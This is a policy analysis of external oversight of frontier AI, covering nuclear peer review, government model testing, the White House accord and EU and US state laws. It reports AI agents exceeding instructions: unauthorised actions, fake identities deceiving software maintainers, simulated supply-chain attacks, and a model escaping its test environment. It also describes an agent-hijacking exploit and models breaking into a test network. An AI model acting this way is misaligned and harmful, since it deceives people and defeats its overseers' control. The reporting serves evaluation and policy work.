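INPO had seen poor discipline, but its reports up to then don't mention operators sleeping in the control room. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to work alongside the crews and make them more professional, exposed the sleeping. They told managers and, when that didn't help, the NRC. The agency received the information on March 24, 1987 and ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). In later interviews, staff described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

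| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance | |
| December 1985 | Grade 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Fines the company $200,000 |
| October 1986 | Grade 4 | |
| March 1987 | | Orders the shutdown |
| September 1987 | Grade 5 | Rebukes the company in public |
| January 1988 | Writes to the board | |
| August 1988 | | Proposes a record $1.25 million fine |
| April 1989 | | Allows a restart |

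The regulator's own papers don't support the oil-spill commission's statement that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, says the NRC issued the order after its investigators had validated the information it received that March. Pate's letter lists 31 events, none of which is INPO telling the NRC about the 5. The agency had reached a similar view by itself, since its 1986 fine was for a series of operator errors that it blamed partly on "a generally complacent attitude" (NRC).

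Pate's list also contains no sign that the insurer made a difference, although Philadelphia Electric had told INPO in November 1984 to send the insurer every evaluation report.

INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. In August 1987, Pate warned the board's committee that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the changes were unlikely to last because the problem was at headquarters. Everett was still resisting in October. After another highly critical INPO visit, he asked, in effect, why its team was reporting all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

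In his January letter, Pate told the board that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held responsible. He also wanted the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC to see the letter. Several top executives then lost their jobs, and the case established INPO's reputation in the industry. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed both corporate and plant management.

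The plant stayed shut for two years. Before the NRC let it restart, NRC staff said the company had dealt with the "root causes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The agency had also proposed fining 33 individual operators $500 to $1,000 each, the first fines of their kind (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*).

INPO diagnosed the underlying problem correctly, but the owner failed to fix it for about 27 months, until the regulator stepped in. Peer pressure, private grades and an informed insurer weren't enough. The case also suggests that embedded evaluators work better than occasional visitors, because the engineers who worked every shift saw what a team of experts had missed on a two-week visit, and could report it to someone with the power to act.

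### Has INPO made nuclear power safer?

American nuclear plants have improved since the 1980s. The oil-spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns per year and a sixfold fall in "collective radiation accident rates". It concluded that INPO appeared to have helped.

It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and utilities make more money from a reactor that rarely shuts down unexpectedly. Every nuclear utility in the country belongs to INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

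The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which the commission cites. Rees describes how each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident, and how the utilities then united because an unsafe plant anywhere threatened them all. His account explains well why they cooperated, but it doesn't measure how many accidents they prevented.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with poor grades went on to have more incidents. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s, and by about 2010 at least 80% of sites were getting a 1 or a 2. The plants may have earned those grades, or the graders may have become more lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, has criticised INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds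 it. Utilities have a good argument for secrecy, since managers would probably be less open with evaluators if the findings were made public.

Sleeping on duty later recurred at Peach Bottom, this time among security officers. Managers again knew about and tolerated it, according to UCS's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, which discusses an NRC finding from 2008. One plant is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but neither INPO nor the NRC had permanently fixed the problem at this one.

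Electric utilities have also tried self-policing without a strong regulator behind it. They opposed rules on coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency relented. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The comparison with INPO isn't exact, because the utilities' plan didn't involve peer inspections, but it suggests that INPO's success owes a lot to the NRC.

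### Film ratings

Film ratings, the precedent Musk himself offered, have less in common with his proposal. Hollywood's trade association, now called the Motion Picture Association (MPA), introduced them in 1968, partly to head off government censorship. The MPA still links ratings to avoiding censorship, saying in its *Remarks & Testimonies* that audiences should be able to trust that cinema "remains free from censorship".

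A board of parents watches each finished film and votes on a rating, from G for all ages to NC-17 for adults only. A film-maker who dislikes the result can appeal, or cut scenes and resubmit the film. No federal law requires a rating, but the big studios submit their films and most cinemas enforce the age limits.

The raters judge whether a film suits children of a certain age, which parents are well placed to do. They can see everything the audience will see, and the film is the same whether or not they are watching. AI testers have to look for faults that even the developer may not know about, in a model that can give a different answer each time and may recognise that it is being tested.

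Film ratings aren't peer review either, because Disney doesn't rate Universal's films. The system is closer to SAFA, the labs' planned standards body. Film ratings do show that an industry can keep a voluntary scheme going for decades if distributors support it and the alternative is regulation.

Similar ratings might help parents choose a chatbot. An article in ProMarket proposes a ratings system for AI after lawsuits over two teenagers who died by suicide following long use of AI companions. Even for this purpose, rating a chatbot would be harder than rating a film, because a rater would need to hold many long conversations to catch faults like the encouragement of delusions seen in the 2025 exchange.

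### How AI labs differ from nuclear operators

AI labs share the main motive Rees describes, because a serious accident at one lab could bring restrictions on all of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, some members of Congress called for more regulation of AI models in general. As in nuclear power, only a few companies are involved, and the government struggles to match their salaries.

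But a lab can also gain from a rival's accident, because a business that loses confidence in one AI model can switch to another within days. In the 1980s, a household in Philadelphia couldn't switch to another electricity company, so Philadelphia Electric lost no customers by showing other utilities its faults, and those utilities had little to gain by exaggerating them.

Competition doesn't necessarily rule out peer review. INPO survived when several states began opening their electricity markets in the late 1990s. But every plant sells the same electricity, so a visiting engineer is unlikely to find a secret that would help her own company sell a better product. The oil-spill commission thought secrecy would be a bigger obstacle in offshore drilling, where companies compete on technology, and AI labs compete on technology even more directly.

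Reactors also change slowly. INPO could list the problems that recurred at Peach Bottom from one evaluation to the next because it was evaluating the same plant. A lab may replace its best model several times in two years, the interval between INPO visits to a plant. A lab's habits last longer, and INPO mostly examines habits, such as whether staff follow procedures and whether managers listen to bad news. INPO's method would therefore be better suited to inspecting how a lab contains and monitors its models than to testing one model through an API. Such an inspection would also mean letting a competitor's engineers walk around the lab for two weeks, which labs would probably resist more than anything Musk has asked for.

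The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is the regulator. A utility needs a licence to run a reactor, and the NRC issued its shutdown order a week after receiving a tip. No American agency licenses frontier models. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), yet in the summer of 2026 it improvised regulation of Fable and then GPT-5.6. A lab that ignored its peers would therefore face some risk of government action, but it couldn't know in advance what would trigger it.

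## Voluntary testing by governments and the White House accord

Two government bodies, CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK, regularly test frontier models before release. Neither sells a competing model, so a developer has less to fear from them than from a rival. But they can test a model only if its developer agrees, and they can't stop a launch.

### How governments get the models

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which therefore shows models to the government even though it doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta is a Forum member but was not among these five companies.

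The agreements cover testing before and after release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency for standards. Developers frequently supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

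NIST's announcement doesn't explain what CAISI may publish or whether developers can object. Results on unannounced models are unlikely to be published, so outsiders can't judge most of this work.

OpenAI chose to describe one result of this testing in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's own staff had missed this, which supports Musk's argument about developers' blind spots, but the tester who found it was a government body rather than a rival lab.

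UK AISI also relies on agreements. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. UK AISI publishes many of its results, including tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and two joint evaluations with its American counterpart in 2024. It has also tested labs' internal monitoring systems by attacking them, which a tester with only API access couldn't do.

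None of this gives UK AISI a right to test future models. Anthropic reportedly declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute had no way to require access.

Government testers can also cause the kind of accident they are trying to prevent. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceived people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safety filters. It disclosed the incident itself and then changed its security, but the case weakens any assumption that a dangerous model is safer with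 a government than with a rival lab.

### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

On September 28, 2026, UK AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. The test examined whether Astra would go beyond its instructions during a security exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. The test was entirely simulated, and the filters that normally block such activity were off.

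Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra invented people to deceive developers or used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

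Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This makes the result harder to interpret, since a person who got the same answer from a manager might also feel authorised. The ambiguous reply doesn't explain the attacks that followed the stricter instructions.

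UK AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra can notice simulations, but it thinks the model could attempt something similar outside one. The institute based the test partly on earlier incidents and found this useful, but the method can't reveal failures that no previous model has shown. It also depends on labs telling testers about their incidents, including embarrassing ones.

The institute published these findings 25 days after OpenAI published Astra's system card, too late to inform customers at launch. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block the behaviour, so releasing the model wasn't necessarily reckless. But OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

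A more recent test is relevant to Musk's claim that officials lack the expertise to judge frontier models. UK AISI and SpecterOps, an American security firm, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

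UK AISI attached many caveats. The network had no human defenders, some standard Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. The centre's Peter Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, a government body designed a test that clearly separated one generation of models from the next, which many public benchmarks now fail to do. Governments have had cybersecurity experts for decades, but they may have much less expertise in subjects such as whether a model is secretly working against its developer.

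### The June order and the August framework

In June 2026 the US government added a second route for testing unreleased models, run mainly by its security agencies. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the full text of the order, which Donald Trump signed on June 2. The process has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
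2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is above the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

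The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. The benchmark covers only hacking, so being unusually good at designing pathogens would not put a model over the threshold.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. Thirty days would be generous for outside testing, since Apollo had only three days with Astra. The order does not mention CAISI, which the Commerce Department had presented a month earlier as the industry's main contact for testing. NIST's director is only one of the officials the security agencies must consult.

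A White House official said the administration had completed the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On August 4, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework.

Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies will review them.

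Testing a launch-ready version is the right way to judge what customers will get, but it happens too late to catch a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The framework may partly address this problem, because a developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. That would be a major concession from a company in the middle of a launch, but it wouldn't cover the months before the review.

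The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which spares small developers some paperwork but also exempts the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an ability that officials review in a closed American model this winter could be available in an unreviewed, freely downloadable model by summer.

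Governments can test an open model without anyone's permission once it is released. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

### Who checks the NSA?

Groups with differing views on AI regulation have objected to the secrecy. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, advocates of AI regulation and their allies asked Trump to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge.

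The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It adds that there are no public criteria for trusted partners, who gain a commercial advantage by using the most powerful models before their competitors do.

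Liu would keep the benchmark classified but have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check it. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

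This would stop developers from paying their own assessors, which has been a problem with Anthropic's Accenture arrangement. It would do less to make assessors independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. A centre that depends on the department for contracts may hesitate to tell it that its benchmark is wrong. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners looks like the easier improvement, since they needn't reveal anything about how the NSA measures hacking.

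The events of June give some support to Thierer's phrase about licensing, though it may sound exaggerated for a voluntary scheme. The Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 only ten days after Trump signed the order. That month, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product in one evening will be more reluctant to refuse a request.

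The threat of export controls gives officials more influence than the order does. That influence is unpredictable, because a developer can't find out in advance which results would lead officials to act.

### The White House accord

On September 29, about two weeks after describing his plan at the All-In Summit, Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord therefore includes all five American labs on Musk's list. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the planned standards body SAFA had included all five.

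Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies develop frontier models and are members of the Forum.

The one-page accord calls for each company to set up four layers of control. Officials met the companies on December 3 and agreed on the first dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters.

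| Layer | What each company should do | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
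| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The first layer covers training as well as launch, so it addresses break-ins like the one at Hugging Face more directly than Musk's proposal or the August framework. The accord does not call for companies to let anyone test a model before release. The auditor examines a company's controls, which is closer to INPO's work at nuclear plants than to Apollo's testing of new models.

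The accord also leaves most of the difficult choices to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company can presumably choose and pay its own auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators and may have to change very little, while Meta and xAI could have to change much more.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It sets no penalty for missing any of its dates. The first body to review a company's compliance will be a committee of that company's own board, and the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting. This fits the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*.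 Zuckerberg had made much the same argument against industry-wide coordination.

He still called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop these standards, which governments could later turn into law. The meetings would be a natural place to hold the regular safety calls Musk wanted in July, and possibly to arrange peer tests, though the accord commits them to neither. No Chinese company signed the accord.

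### The Paris call

In November, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway agreed on the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and shut down their systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit. Signatories also agreed to disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they pose.

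The promise to shut systems down goes further than anything in the White House accord. If a company kept that promise, customers could lose a service they depend on, as Anthropic's customers did when Fable 5 went offline. But it is unclear who would decide that things had gone wrong, or how anyone would enforce it.

The US and China, where most of the leading labs are based, did not sign the call. Neither did Google and Meta, although both had signed the accord in Washington. Britain, whose institute does much of the testing, is also not among the six countries that signed. So far, the call has mainly added promises from two companies that had already made several. It remains open to new signatories.

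### Have the labs kept their promises?

xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 is a clear case of a lab not doing what it had promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had joined other labs in committing to disclose their models' abilities and be open about the results of risk assessments. It then launched Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

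Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly called the lack of reporting "reckless". He works for a competitor, so his criticism calls for some caution, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing the reports on them, though most leading labs had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models.

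xAI did publish a short model card for Grok 4 that August, about six weeks after the launch, and it published one with Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Its 2026 agreement with CAISI is another step towards the other labs' practice. The public criticism may have helped, although xAI never said so. It faced no formal penalty for the delay, and customers had already been using the model for weeks when the card appeared.

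Anthropic, by contrast, changed its promise openly. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the model it was building. Its main reason was that a pause by one careful developer would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on and took the lead.

The argument is reasonable and consistent with Amodei's later call for all the frontier labs to slow down together. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. A promise to pause is most valuable when competition is fierce, because that is when a company is most tempted to go ahead with weak safeguards. If the company can withdraw the promise because of competition, outsiders shouldn't have relied on it much.

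OpenAI also kept the promise it made before releasing Astra to work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. UK AISI and Apollo both tested it. OpenAI published a system card on September 3 and expanded the alignment section six days later. In that correction, it said that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI would have had little reason to add this if it only wanted favourable publicity.

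OpenAI also promised to pause internal work with Astra wherever that work didn't yet meet its new security requirements. This probably disrupted OpenAI's work more than publishing a report would have, since it slowed the company's own researchers. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own statements that it followed through.

The promises that companies have kept were mostly to show or publish something, and usually left them free to decide when to launch. Outsiders could easily see whether OpenAI had released a system card, and that xAI hadn't. They will also be able to check whether companies have hired an auditor, as promised under the White House accord, if the companies name the auditor. It will be much harder to see whether companies follow the auditor's advice, because the accord's reports go to the company's board and the published timeline gives no date for making them public.

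## What binding law requires in the European Union and the US states

xAI broke a promise but apparently no law when it launched Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025. The same launch today would probably violate a California law that took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules since August 2026.

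These laws mostly require developers to assess their own models, publish some of the results and report serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to let a competitor test its model or to get a government's approval before release.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty at release | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Code of practice calls for independent testers, with exceptions |
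| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a report on the model | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Publish a report on the model | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Publish a report on the model | Annual audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Publish a report on the model | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |

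### What the EU asks of the most capable models

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training.

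Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders.

The article does not say who should do the testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model before release. A signatory can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Companies could use the second exception often, since few organisations do this work.

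OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on outside testers. Musk's company had therefore accepted independent testing a year before he proposed testing by rivals. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the Act itself requires companies to use external experts to test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's wording is weaker, since its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", which a company outside the code could read as allowing either.

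### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can escalate from demanding documents and information to evaluating the model itself, and finally to ordering the developer to act.

The second power comes closest to compulsory outside testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the legal text, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or ask for the source code, and it must set a deadline and state the fine for refusing. It can also appoint experts to do the evaluation, but they must be independent of every AI developer, so the Commission couldn't send OpenAI's staff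 to test a Google model.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the Commission has only requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

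The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, and sent both companies more questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced a model evaluation under Article 92, a restriction or a fine.

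### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu, 2024). Some legal experts conclude that the Act doesn't apply to the break-in at all.

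A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a different answer. They said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale. But on the official's reading, the law applies only after the model has escaped, which is too late to make the developer contain it properly. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader reading, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A court may have to choose between these readings, and a narrow ruling would leave unreleased models mostly outside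 the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect model weights. Each new model needs a public report by the time it launches. The report must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the law does not require developers to involve them.

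The law also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified on that ground.

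New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. Neither law requires an audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Developers will have to hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, and send the agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026). The audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Davis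 Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification. This is a big step, but the audit mainly shows whether a company did what its framework promised. The auditor may never test an unreleased model, and a company with a weak framework could pass.

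Two other California bills deal with testers rather than developers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that volunteered for certification would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their independence. Neither bill would require developers to hire a certifier or auditor. California still had no audit requirement when Illinois passed its law.

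### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The federal bill goes further than the state laws. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds duties for bigger companies. "Large" developers, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years and revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own framework. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

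The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor because it would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. To apply it, the verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would review internal use of models as well as released models.

The process would run as follows:

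1. The verifier reports at least every six months, and sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any weaknesses.
3. The verifier has seven days to say in writing whether those fixes are adequate.
4. The developer publishes the report, with redactions that officials can review.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

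The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify the order. This process would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would replace improvised measures like the export controls on Fable, at least when officials cited that risk.

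A rival lab could not be the verifier, because the Commerce Department would have to find an applicant independent of the AI industry before licensing it. A verifier's subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The rules for the annual audit are looser. They bar an auditor if either it or the developer has a financial interest in the other, which would exclude Amazon from auditing Anthropic but doesn't clearly exclude a competitor with no stake.

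The bill would allow labs to adopt Musk's scheme voluntarily. Giving another company a model mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it, so a lab could let rivals evaluate an unreleased model without first publishing its report.

The bill is still far from becoming law. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By then Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without him, Lau and colleagues reported. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help to build new models and would preserve stricter state laws. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind and was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that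 she had released only a summary.

Another bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would come closer to requiring government approval of models. It would make the most powerful developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It has not become law either.

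### What compulsion adds

A law can bind a company that would rather not take part. Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask for access to new models. OpenAI offered it, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to let EU institutions use Claude Mythos, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Regnier replied that once the AI Office had its powers, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed. Agence Europe reported that by the time the powers took effect, Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The approaching deadline may have contributed to that offer, though Anthropic could also have had its own reasons.

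Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Office can still demand its documents and evaluate its models. The Frontier Model Forum and SAFA have no such power over a company that stays out.

Labs racing each other should also be more likely to keep to legal requirements than to voluntary commitments. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause partly because less careful competitors might carry on, and a law that binds every competitor removes that reason.

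But the American laws only partly achieve this, because each developer writes its own framework. Under SB 53, a company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its pledge and still complied. Such a law makes a company keep the commitments in its current framework, but not those it has since removed. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks and verifiers judge whether each framework is adequate.

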